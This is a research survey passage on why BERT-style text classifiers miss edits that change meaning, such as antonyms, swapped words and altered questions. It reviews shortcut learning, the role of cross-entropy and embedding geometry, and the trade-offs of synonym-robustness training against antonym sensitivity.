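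BERT scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but scored far below the chance level of 50% when the hypothesis didn't follow. It got every pair wrong where the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so difficulty alone can't explain why BERT's errors were almost all on pairs where it didn't.

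BERT presumably recognises that a sentence follows from itself, so its errors on swapped subjects and objects count as undersensitivity for the same reason as those on PAWS. The strict rule can't explain missed antonyms, because the antonym usually isn't in the premise. A looser rule, under which the model is more likely to predict entailment as more words match, would explain both failures, but the counts in the table don't test it.

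McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data and fine-tuned BERT again. It now did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4% instead of 84.1%. The network and the loss were the same in both cases, so the added data must have made the difference.

BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT did well on some of these, such as sentences that begin with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But when the only passive premises in its training data were ones that don't entail the hypothesis, it got every passive pair wrong where the premise did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another. The extra training also helped on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier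 than a dog. It helped a lot with short sentences and modestly with long ones.

These results mostly favour the explanation that BERT represents sentence structure but doesn't learn to use it for inference. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* found that a small number of MNLI examples with the subject and object swapped was enough to make BERT more sensitive to sentence structure in general. Passives were an exception, and the paper suggests that BERT's pretrained vectors may not represent them adequately.

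### Only one possible answer in the passage

In question answering, a model can use the type of answer a question calls for as a shortcut. If a passage mentions only one number, the model can answer any "How many" question about it by picking that number, without using the rest of the question. A model trained on such passages should do badly when a passage contains several numbers.

Welbl and colleagues tested this prediction with SQuAD 1.1 questions whose answers were people, dates or numbers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on passages with only one candidate answer of the right type and tested it on passages with several. They trained a second model on the same passages but added questions that had been altered, for example by changing a name, so that the passage didn't answer them. These questions were labelled "no answer". As a control, they mixed the training and test material and split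 it again, so that both parts contained both kinds of passage. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Answer type | One-candidate passages | Same, plus altered questions | Control with mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The altered questions raised the scores by 3.5, 7.4 and 10.9 points. They keep the passage and its single number but change the correct output from that number to "no answer". The model therefore has to use the details of the question, because it can no longer rely on the number being there. It was then better at choosing among several candidates, which is a different skill from declining to answer.

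The second model still scored far below the control. The altered questions closed only 23% to 34% of the gap between the first model and the control, depending on the answer type. This comparison understates their effect because the control's test passages were also easier. Some had only one candidate, while all those in the main test had several.

The experiment shows that the training passages can determine how much of a question BERT uses. It doesn't measure undersensitivity directly, because Welbl and colleagues didn't report how often these models repeated an answer after a question changed. It also exaggerates a bias that is weaker in the full dataset, where many passages have several candidate answers. The best evidence that the shortcut matters in ordinary training is that "what" questions are less vulnerable to name swaps, but this is only a correlation.

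### Does the training loss reward using all the evidence?

Shortcuts in the data do more harm because training does not reward a model for using every relevant word. Classifiers normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a single word such as "awful" is enough to bring p to 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and the rest of the review can reduce it by at most that much. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls to 1% of its maximum.

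Jacobsen and colleagues make this argument in terms of mutual information. I(y; x) measures how much knowing the input x reduces uncertainty about the label y. Their invertible image classifier keeps all the information in an image, but uses only some of its final numbers, zₛ, to predict the label. The remaining numbers, zₙ, have no effect on the prediction. The total information about the label is therefore

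I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ).

The last term is the information zₙ adds about the label once zₛ is known. If zₛ determines the label of every training image, this term is zero and using zₙ cannot lower the cross-entropy further. Yet zₙ may contain independent evidence about the label. An edit that changes only that evidence can change what the image shows without changing the prediction.

Their network had left such evidence unused. After the network had ordinary training on handwritten digits, a new classifier given only zₙ identified the digits better than the network did. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second classifier during training to predict the label from zₙ, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the label out of zₙ. They also added a training term that penalizes dependence between zₛ and zₙ.

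To test the new loss, they added a pixel to each training image, placed so that its position indicated the digit, and left it out of the test images. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 57.1% of the test images. The new loss reduced that to 34.7%. They also tried background textures that indicated the digit in training but were paired with digits at random in the test images. There, the new loss reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%. Ordinary cross-entropy clearly contributes to the problem, but the network trained with the new loss still relied heavily on the pixel, since it misclassified about a third of the digits without it.

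The first part of the argument also applies to text, since fine-tuning BERT normally uses the same loss. The remedy is harder to transfer because BERT isn't invertible, so researchers can't collect everything its output layer ignores in a set of numbers like zₙ. The proof that the new loss helps also assumes that zₛ and zₙ don't reveal more together than separately, and language often breaks this assumption. Suppose that "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common in a set of reviews. Knowing only whether a review contains "not" doesn't help predict its label, and neither does knowing only whether it contains "good" or "bad", but the two facts together determine the label.

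Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a related explanation and test it on text. They first trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of an artificial task with 300 inputs. One input always equals the label, +1 or −1. A second is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. The model could have classified everything correctly using the first input alone. It reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers made the second input disagree with the label 90% of the time.

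Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the scores of correct labels. The easiest way to raise them is to rely on the larger input, since a small weight on it produces a high score. The model then uses the noise to memorise the examples where that input predicts the wrong label. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that remove the larger input's advantage by discouraging very high scores. All four improved accuracy on the artificial task.

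They also tested these losses on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, where mentions of certain demographic groups are a misleading clue. They divided the comments by label and group mentioned. Accuracy on the category where the model did worst was 60.1% with cross-entropy and 67.8% to 69.9% with the new losses. Changing the loss can therefore reduce a text classifier's reliance on a shortcut. But the comments were not edited versions of one another, so the result doesn't show that the new losses would help a model notice when a word is replaced with its antonym.

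Cross-entropy seems to let a model rely on a shortcut when the training data contains one, but it doesn't make the failure inevitable. With the same loss, BERT learned to handle most of the HANS pairs, the rearranged Quora questions in PAWS and the rewritten film reviews once its training data included examples of them.

### Are opposites too close together after pretraining?

Pretraining could cause the failure if it gave words with opposite meanings nearly the same vectors. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates the problem with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Methods that learn a word's meaning from its neighbours tend to place "hot" and "cold" close together because both fit the same sentences. BERT's pretraining could have a similar effect, since either word would be a good guess for the hidden last word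 of "the water is…". Names could also get similar vectors, because a sentence about a treaty could mention almost any country.

If this explanation is right, models should miss more changes when the two words have more similar vectors. Glockner and colleagues found this pattern in their antonym test, but in a pre-BERT network whose word vectors stayed fixed. Welbl and colleagues suggest the same cause for BERT's errors with countries and cities, but the evidence they cite also comes from older methods that give each word the same vector in every context.

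BERT's vectors change with context, but distances between them are hard to interpret. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed one letter in a word and compared its final vectors before and after. For example, they changed "contenders", which BERT splits into "contender" and "s", to "contelders", which it splits into "con", "tel" and "ders". Even with 100 words of context, vectors for words that were originally a single piece had an average rank correlation of only about 0.5 with those of their misspelled versions, where 1 would mean that the numbers in both vectors had the same order. A reader would recognise most of these misspellings, yet they change the vectors substantially, so distance is a poor measure of meaning.

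How similar two words appear also depends on the measure. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, was close to 1 between RoBERTa's vectors for original and misspelled words, even though their rank correlations were low. Transformers tend to produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, so "hot" and "cold" might have a high cosine similarity just because most pairs of words do.

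In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared how close a model's vectors are with what information they contain. They ran 1,000 word pairs for each of five relations, including synonyms and antonyms, through three GPT-type models. Beyond the first layer, cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to identify which of the five relations held between two words in sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

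Using each model's best layer, the probe recognised 68% of the antonym pairs in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and 98% in the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. Antonymy was the easiest of the four relations to detect and synonymy was the hardest, with the probe recognising 49% and 74% of synonym pairs in the same two models. The test pairs contained no words from the training pairs, so the probe can't have memorised individual words. It might sometimes have used spelling, since many antonyms differ only by a prefix such as "un-". Still, two vectors can evidently be close together and differ in a way a simple classifier can detect.

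Other work from 2026 looks for the directions in which vectors move when meaning changes. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, gave models a text, several paraphrases of it, and several versions with a different meaning. For any direction v, they calculated the ratio

λ(v) = (vᵀS꜀v) / (vᵀSₚv),

where S꜀ summarises how the text's vector moves when the meaning changes and Sₚ how it moves under paraphrase. A high ratio means that the vector moves along v mainly when the meaning changes. They found that changes of meaning moved the vectors largely outside the directions in which paraphrases moved them. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, went further and described individual changes of meaning as combinations of a few reusable directions, which also affected the models' predictions.

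If the same is true of BERT, its output layer could in principle learn to respond to "sameness" and ignore "digitized" in the Quora example. But Diera and Scherp warn that encoders may represent these relations differently from the models they tested. Dasgupta and colleagues also mainly analysed the vector of a text's last word, which GPT-type models use to predict the next word. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) cites a finding that some of BERT's attention heads, which pass information between words, link synonyms and antonyms alike. Such a head would signal that "gain" and "lose" are related but not that they are opposites, although other parts of the network might supply that information.

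### Do the models use word order?

A model that mostly ignored word order would miss changes of meaning that came from rearranging the same words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested for this using base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers for each label, and altered one sentence in each. The table gives the average share of predictions that stayed the same. A model that gave every altered example the same label would score 50%.

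| Task | What the model decides | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | whether two questions are duplicates | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are equivalent | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence is positive or negative | 84.0% | 97.8% |
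| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The last column is more relevant because shuffling produces word salad, which makes it hard to judge whether the label should change. The models kept their predictions for 86.9% of QQP pairs. Even if these included every non-duplicate pair, the models must have kept their predictions for at least 74% of the duplicates. By the same calculation, they kept them for at least 93% of equivalent MRPC pairs. But nobody checked whether the swaps changed the correct labels. Swapping the nouns in "cats and dogs" doesn't change the meaning, while one of the QQP swaps produced "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The PAWS pairs are better evidence that models miss meaningful changes of order, because people checked them.

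The encoders can use word order. When the same pretrained networks were fine-tuned on CoLA to judge grammar, they labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable. Their insensitivity to word order on the other tasks must therefore come largely from fine-tuning on those tasks.

To find out what the models use instead, Pham and colleagues estimated which word in each SST-2 sentence contributed most to RoBERTa's prediction. When a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed it as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. However, they analysed only sentences that RoBERTa still classified correctly when the words were shuffled in five different ways, which favours sentences with one decisive word.

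An experiment on QNLI identified 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads that link similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever those words appear. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on questions the model had originally got right, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. RoBERTa therefore depends on matching words to do this task.

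This doesn't prove that matching words makes the model miss changes of meaning, since any reader has to connect a question with the relevant words in the passage. Unexpectedly, the heads seem to matter more for rejecting a passage than for accepting one. On random examples that had survived five shuffles, accuracy fell to 91% for passages that answer the question. It fell to 78% on a sample with equal numbers of both labels, which implies about 65% for passages that don't answer the question.

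In another experiment, the researchers tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by training it, before fine-tuning on a task, to tell that task's real sentences from copies with two words swapped. The share of predictions that stayed the same when QQP questions were shuffled then fell from 87.7% to 77.1%, with similar drops on the other four tasks. Yet average accuracy on normal text rose by only 0.07 points on QQP and fell by 0.28 on SST-2. The largest gain was about one point, on RTE. A model can apparently become much more sensitive to word order and gain almost nothing on these tests, so ordinary fine-tuning does little to encourage that sensitivity.

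The extra training may only have taught RoBERTa to detect damaged sentences. Pham and colleagues didn't test whether it could also detect changes that leave a sentence readable, such as changing "a bad person becoming good" to "a good person becoming bad".

### Which causes have researchers tested directly?

The best-supported explanation is that the models learn shortcuts from their training data. When researchers changed the training examples for inference, paraphrase, sentiment and question-answering tasks, the same kind of network used more of the relevant words. These experiments show that the training data affects the failure, but they don't show how much of a model's error rate comes from any one shortcut.

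There is causal evidence that the training loss contributes to this problem in image models and to one shortcut in toxic-comment detection. Whether it also makes models miss antonyms or altered questions is still conjecture. Weak use of word order is probably more a result of the training data than a separate cause, since the same encoders do use word order when fine-tuned on CoLA.

The least tested explanation is that pretrained vectors for opposites are close together. A method called counter-fitting uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to push the vectors of opposites apart. Researchers could test the explanation by adjusting BERT's vectors in a similar way, fine-tuning the model as usual, and counting the antonyms it misses. None of the studies discussed here did this.

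## Can training correct the failure, and at what cost?

BERT missed fewer changes of meaning once its training data included film reviews that people had rewritten or Quora questions with their words rearranged. But much of the research on making text classifiers more robust has tried to stop models from changing their predictions when words are replaced with synonyms, and this training can make them miss more antonyms.

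### Training on synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) trains a classifier on randomly reworded texts. Each word gets a set of up to 100 replacements, which can include its synonyms and their synonyms. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors in GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Each training step replaces the words in a batch of texts with random members of their sets and leaves the labels unchanged.

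The finished classifier also rewords each new text many times and returns the most common prediction. This makes it possible to prove that certain edits can't change the result. Let g(x, c) be the share of random rewordings of x that get the label c. Replacing words in x with synonyms changes the pool of possible rewordings, but the old and new pools overlap, so no label's share can change by more than some number q. If y is the correct label and c is the runner-up, the prediction is safe as long as

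g(x, y) − g(x, c) − 2q > 0.

For example, suppose 95% of the rewordings of a review come out positive and 5% negative, and q is 0.3. The left side is then 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.6 = 0.3, so no combination of permitted synonyms can make the prediction negative. With BERT, Ye and colleagues could certify that the prediction was correct and unchangeable for 87.35% of IMDb reviews. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of reviews correctly, but only 20.1% when an attacker could replace words.

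The proof covers every replacement the synonym sets permit, so if one of them changes the correct label, the proof guarantees that the classifier will miss the change.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random replacements for 15 passes over the data, then ran their synonym and antonym searches. They also tested A2T, a 2021 method that attacks the model during training and trains it on the resulting texts. The table gives the share of eligible inputs on which each search succeeded.

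| Model and dataset | Antonyms, normal | Antonyms, A2T | Antonyms, SAFER | Synonyms, normal | Synonyms, A2T | Synonyms, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% |

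SAFER cut synonym failures by more than two-thirds in every row, but it raised antonym failures by 5 to 11 points. BERT's antonym failures also rose by 9 points on MRPC and 2 points on SNLI. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so a standard test would not have revealed the change.

The trade-off doesn't appear everywhere. A2T changed antonym failures on MNLI by only about one point, and on QQP it improved BERT on both tests. These A2T figures come from single runs. Chen and colleagues also tested edits that add or remove a negation instead of using an antonym. As SAFER training went on, models missed more of these edits on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI.

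The amount of synonym training may matter. A2T reduced synonym failures much less than SAFER did. With SAFER, smaller training batches led to fewer synonym failures and more antonym failures, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the synonym examples. A smaller batch also means more updates per pass over the data, so these models may simply have been trained more.

Part of the rise in antonym failures may come from the way the test works. A normally trained BERT sometimes succeeds only because it reacts to new wording, and SAFER makes such reactions rarer. Testing each model on the same number of single-word synonym swaps would show how many successes came from these reactions, but the synonym search could change any number of words, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

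### Distance and the correct label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Robustness training usually requires a model to keep its prediction for every input within a certain distance d of the original. Suppose that x₁ has the same correct label as x and x₂ has a different one, but

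d(x, x₁) > d(x, x₂).

If a paraphrase x₁ is farther from the original than x₂, whose meaning has changed, a model that keeps its prediction for everything up to the distance of x₁ must wrongly keep it for x₂ too. This can happen when distance is the number of changed words, because a paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question, while changing "gain" to "lose" replaces only one.

Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images of handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit. Models trained to resist changes of that size kept their original predictions. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued that resistance to small changes could make models more vulnerable to edits that alter the correct label.

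A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. If inputs with the same label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, a classifier could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

The explanation fits SAFER less well. SAFER uses word vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which pushes antonyms apart, so it rarely trains a model to treat "gain" and "lose" as equivalent. If a mismatch between distance and label causes the extra antonym failures, it must do so indirectly. For example, the synonym sets may contain many words that aren't synonyms, and training on these may make a model less responsive to individual words in general.

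### How many of the swaps are real synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the words that such methods treat as interchangeable. They took words that an attack had replaced in news articles and looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. On average, WordNet listed only 0.2 of the 30 as synonyms in the relevant sense and 1.0 as synonyms in another sense. About 1.6 were other forms of the same word, none were antonyms, and the remaining 27 had none of these relations to the original word.

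WordNet leaves out many acceptable replacements, and SAFER's similarity threshold would exclude some of the 27. But taking synonyms directly from WordNet can introduce words that don't fit the sentence, because it lists synonyms for different senses of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could replace "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which fits only another sense of the verb. In an attack that used WordNet's synonyms against BERT, 20% of 26,600 replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms for another of its senses.

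Many attacks try to filter out bad replacements by comparing whole-sentence vectors. Chiang and Lee found that this does little, because sentences with antonyms scored about as high as sentences with synonyms. The filter therefore has much the same weakness as the models under test.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT models that classified news topics and Yelp reviews, then had crowd workers judge 100 word replacements from each attack. The workers saw each replacement in a fragment of about 11 words and rated on a seven-point scale whether it preserved the meaning. Even for the best attack, only 24% of replacements had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and for the worst, only 3% did.

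An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues considered it valid only if every replacement was valid. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with three replacements has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance. From such figures and the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

That estimate applies to attacks, which search for replacements that change BERT's prediction and so tend to find bad ones. SAFER chooses at random from more similar words, and people in the same study accepted replacements more often when the word vectors were closer. But SAFER can replace most of the words in a text at once. If 90% of its replacements were good and it changed ten words in each text, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the training texts would contain no bad replacements.

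Bad synonyms should do more harm in paraphrase and inference tasks than in sentiment or topic classification, where the label less often depends on a single word. One synonym edit in Chen and colleagues' experiment changed "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" to "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". Their training used the same synonym sets, so it rewarded the model for keeping its label after replacements like this.

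This is a plausible reason for the extra antonym failures, but nobody in these studies tested it. A test could compare how many antonyms are missed by a model trained on synonyms that people had checked and by one trained on SAFER's sets, with the same number of replacements. Such tests would also be useful for other defences, such as that of Hauser and colleagues, who trained BERT on replacements deliberately weighted towards less similar words. Their defence cut the success rate of one attack on the Yelp model from 90.5% to 29.8%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but they did not report whether it also made the model worse at noticing real changes of meaning.

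### Adding antonyms to the training

Chen and colleagues propose training on both kinds of edit at once, which they call Balanced Adversarial Training. For each training text x, a program makes one version x₁ by replacing words with synonyms and another version x₂ by using antonyms. Let d be the distance between the vectors that the model produces for two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The better of their two methods adds a "triplet" term to the usual classification loss:

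λ · max(0, d(x, x₁) + m − d(x, x₂)).

The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. The weight λ sets how much the term counts. Suppose the synonym version is at a distance of 0.1 from the original, the antonym version is at 0.2, and m is 1. The expression after λ is then 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If training moves the two versions to 0.05 and 0.8, the expression falls to 0.25. A margin of 1 worked best. Since no distance exceeds 1, the term then keeps affecting training until the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

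| Model and dataset | Antonym failures, normal | Antonym failures, triplet | Synonym failures, normal | Synonym failures, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| BERT, SNLI | 69.9% | 44.2% | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| BERT, MRPC | 67.8% | 45.2% | 8.2% | 6.6% |

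Both kinds of failure became rarer in every row, and accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of normal training, but the gains on synonyms were much smaller than SAFER's. In the other version, which weights the two kinds of edit separately, giving synonyms more weight led to more antonym failures. The training therefore improves the trade-off between the two kinds of failure but does not remove it.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the vectors of 500 MNLI pairs and their edited versions. After normal training or SAFER, the antonym versions lay close to the originals. After Balanced Adversarial Training, they lay farther away. This fits the idea that models miss antonyms because the vectors are too similar. It doesn't show that pretraining was the cause, because the vectors come from fine-tuned models and the new training changed both the loss and the examples.

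### What does a model learn from a list of antonyms?

The training and test sentences were different, but their antonyms all came from WordNet. A model could have memorised particular pairs, learning for example that two questions are not duplicates if one contains "difference" and the other "sameness", without getting any better at recognising opposites in general. One of the older networks in Glockner and colleagues' antonym test relied on familiar word pairs in this way.

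Replacing a word with a random antonym also often makes a sentence clumsy. For example, few people would ask about the "sameness" between analog and digital. A model could learn to separate clumsy sentences from normal ones, which would lower the failure rate even if the model ignored what the new word meant.

A fairer test would keep some antonym pairs out of training. It could also include edits that preserve the meaning by adding "not" along with an antonym. "Is it hard to gain weight?" and "Is it not easy to gain weight?" mean nearly the same thing, but a model that only looked for listed opposites would label them as non-duplicates. Chen and colleagues report neither kind of test for their new method.

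A low failure rate on this search could mean that a model changes its predictions too readily, because the search also counts a failure when a model rightly keeps its prediction after an antonym leaves the label unchanged. A perfect model would have a failure rate of at least about 5% if 5% of the edits left the label unchanged, as Glockner and colleagues' results suggest for simple sentences, and at least about 24% if 24% did, as in LIT's rule-based edits. BERT's 16.2% and RoBERTa's 13.0% on QQP lie between these figures, so without human labels we can't tell whether the models still miss too many antonyms or now change their predictions too often when the label stays the same.

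### Training on questions with no answer

For question answering, Welbl and colleagues made training examples by replacing names in SQuAD 2.0 questions and labelling the new questions "no answer". They added the loss on these examples, weighted by 0.25, to the normal loss. In one version, called data augmentation, they chose the replacements at random. In the other, called adversarial training, they searched for replacements that the current model missed.

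The table shows results for BERT-large. The failure rates come from the name-swap search with 32 or 256 candidates per step. "New names" means none of the replacements in the test had appeared in training. The last three columns give scores on the ordinary test questions.

| Training | Failures, 32 candidates | Failures, 256 candidates | Failures, 256 new names | F1, answerable | Score, unanswerable | F1, all questions |
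|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random replacements | 4.5% | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Searched replacements | 11.0% | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random replacements reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, and most of this gain remained with new names, so BERT had not just memorised the ones in its training data. The searched replacements helped less, even though they targeted the model's own mistakes. Welbl and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another possible reason is that they used an ordinary training example whenever the search found no failure, so an improving model would have seen fewer and fewer altered questions.

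The gain from retraining looks smaller when the search is larger. Training on random replacements cut the failure rate to about a tenth of its original value when the search tried 32 candidates, but only to about a third when it tried 256. The normal model's failure rate had nearly levelled off by 256 candidates, while the retrained model's was still climbing steeply, from 11.9% at 128 to 18.9% at 256. Many questions must still have had a few replacements that would fool the retrained model, and a larger search would probably have found more of them.

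The overall F1 score stayed at 76.5 because a gain of 4.7 points on unanswerable questions, which make up about half the test, offset a loss of 4.9 points on answerable ones. The retrained model is therefore worse for someone who mostly asks questions that the passage answers. The searched replacements lowered the score on answerable questions by only 0.7 points, which might make them the better choice for such a user.

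These scores also depend on how readily the system returns "no answer", which Welbl and colleagues adjusted separately for each model. Making a model more cautious would lower its score on answerable questions and raise its score on unanswerable ones, with or without new training. But caution alone is unlikely to explain the drop in failures, because the failure rate fell by 36 points while the share of ordinary unanswerable questions the model declined rose by only about 5 points.

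On NewsQA, random replacements reduced BERT-base's failures from 37.3% to 20.8% and slightly raised F1 on answerable questions, from 53.1 to 53.6. Searched replacements reduced failures only to 29.1% and lowered that F1 score by 2.7 points. On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, random replacements had caused the larger loss on answerable questions.

The retrained models might simply have learned to predict "no answer" whenever a name in the question is missing from the passage. This rule would also work for new names, so the test with new names can't exclude it. It would fail when a question uses a different name for something the passage mentions, such as "Britain" for "the United Kingdom", which could account for some of the lost points on answerable questions.

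Other results suggest that the models learned more than this rule. The same kind of training helped BERT choose among several candidate answers after it had trained on passages with only one. It also helped on Jia and Liang's passages with a misleading extra sentence, where the F1 score rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on one version and from 74.9 to 76.5 on another. The correct answer is still in those passages, so a model can't improve its score by declining to answer more often. It has to detect that the extra sentence is about a different person or event.

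### Training on passages without the evidence

Chaturvedi and colleagues used a similar approach for passages, which they call intervention-based training. The model sees each CoQA story in three forms: the full story, the story cut off after the evidence, and the story with the evidence deleted. It learns to give the normal answer for the first two and "unknown" for the third. If deleting the evidence also removed the answer, they put the bare answer back at the end of the story, as in their test. For HotpotQA, they used only the full texts and the texts without evidence.

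The table shows how often the models still gave the original answer after the evidence was gone. The versions with a full sentence appeared only in the test.

| Dataset and model | Bare answer, before | Bare answer, after | Full sentence, before | Full sentence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, BERT-base | 48.2% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 36.3% |
| CoQA, BERT-large | 57.8% | 5.1% | 46.3% | 32.9% |
| CoQA, RoBERTa-base | 51.1% | 5.3% | 28.2% | 6.0% |
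| HotpotQA, BERT-base | 48.5% | 0.3% | 52.2% | 2.2% |

The bare-answer results overstate how well the training worked for BERT. On CoQA, BERT-base answered "unknown" 93.1% of the time when the answer appeared on its own, but only 45.5% of the time when it came in a full sentence. BERT seems to have learned partly to recognise a loose word or phrase at the end of a story, which in training was a reliable sign of a missing passage. RoBERTa did about equally well with both forms, so it must have relied less on the loose words.

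BERT did much better with full sentences on HotpotQA, though the deletions there may have left clues of their own. Removing evidence from a Wikipedia article often removes the opening sentence, so the rest may begin with "He assumed this position" without saying who "he" is. A model could learn to answer "unknown" when a text starts with an unexplained pronoun.

The training had little effect on ordinary accuracy for most models. On full CoQA stories, BERT-base's share of exactly correct answers rose from 66.3% to 67.2%, while BERT-large's fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. The largest drop was 3.1 points, for XLNet-large. The models also answered "unknown" too often after the training. On stories cut off after the evidence, where the answer was nearly always available, BERT-base's share of "unknown" answers rose from 2.2% to 7.9%.

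Chaturvedi and colleagues compared the [CLS] token's vector for the full story with its vector for the story without the evidence. In BERT-base, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.33 after the new training. When the shortened story kept the evidence, the similarity to the full story stayed at 0.96. The model had therefore learned to respond strongly to the missing evidence and not to the shorter length, although it may have been responding partly to the loose words.

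This sensitivity didn't carry over to other changes. The models did no better when the evidence was rewritten to reverse the answer, and they still had trouble matching colours to objects in one-sentence stories. The training had taught them to detect missing evidence, but these tests require a model to work out what the evidence means.

Training directly on reversed stories might help, but the examples are hard to produce. A program can delete evidence because the datasets mark where it is. Reversing an answer while keeping the story coherent usually took several changes, and Chaturvedi and colleagues could not produce enough reversed stories by hand for training. Inserting "not" would be easier, but it often disrupts the text and gives the model another superficial clue.

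### Using a language model to write the negations

A large language model can write more varied edits than a list or a rule. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences to improve MPNet, an encoder similar to BERT that turns each sentence into one vector. They kept four negated versions and two hedged ones for each of 31,000 sentences. For example, "I will go to school" could become "I will not go to school" or "I will probably go to school". The negations included "not" and "no", prefixes such as "un-", and antonyms.

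They then fine-tuned MPNet to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones, much as Balanced Adversarial Training does with synonyms and antonyms. In the original model, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". In the fine-tuned model, HedgeMPNet, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

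The clearest gain was on NevIR, a search test built from CONDAQA's edited passages. Each item has two passages and two queries, and the model must rank the right passage first for both queries. Random rankings would succeed on 25% of items, but MPNet succeeded on only 8.1%. To score so far below chance, it must usually have ranked the same passage first for both queries, which is another form of undersensitivity. HedgeMPNet scored 40.6%, a large improvement, but it still failed on most items.

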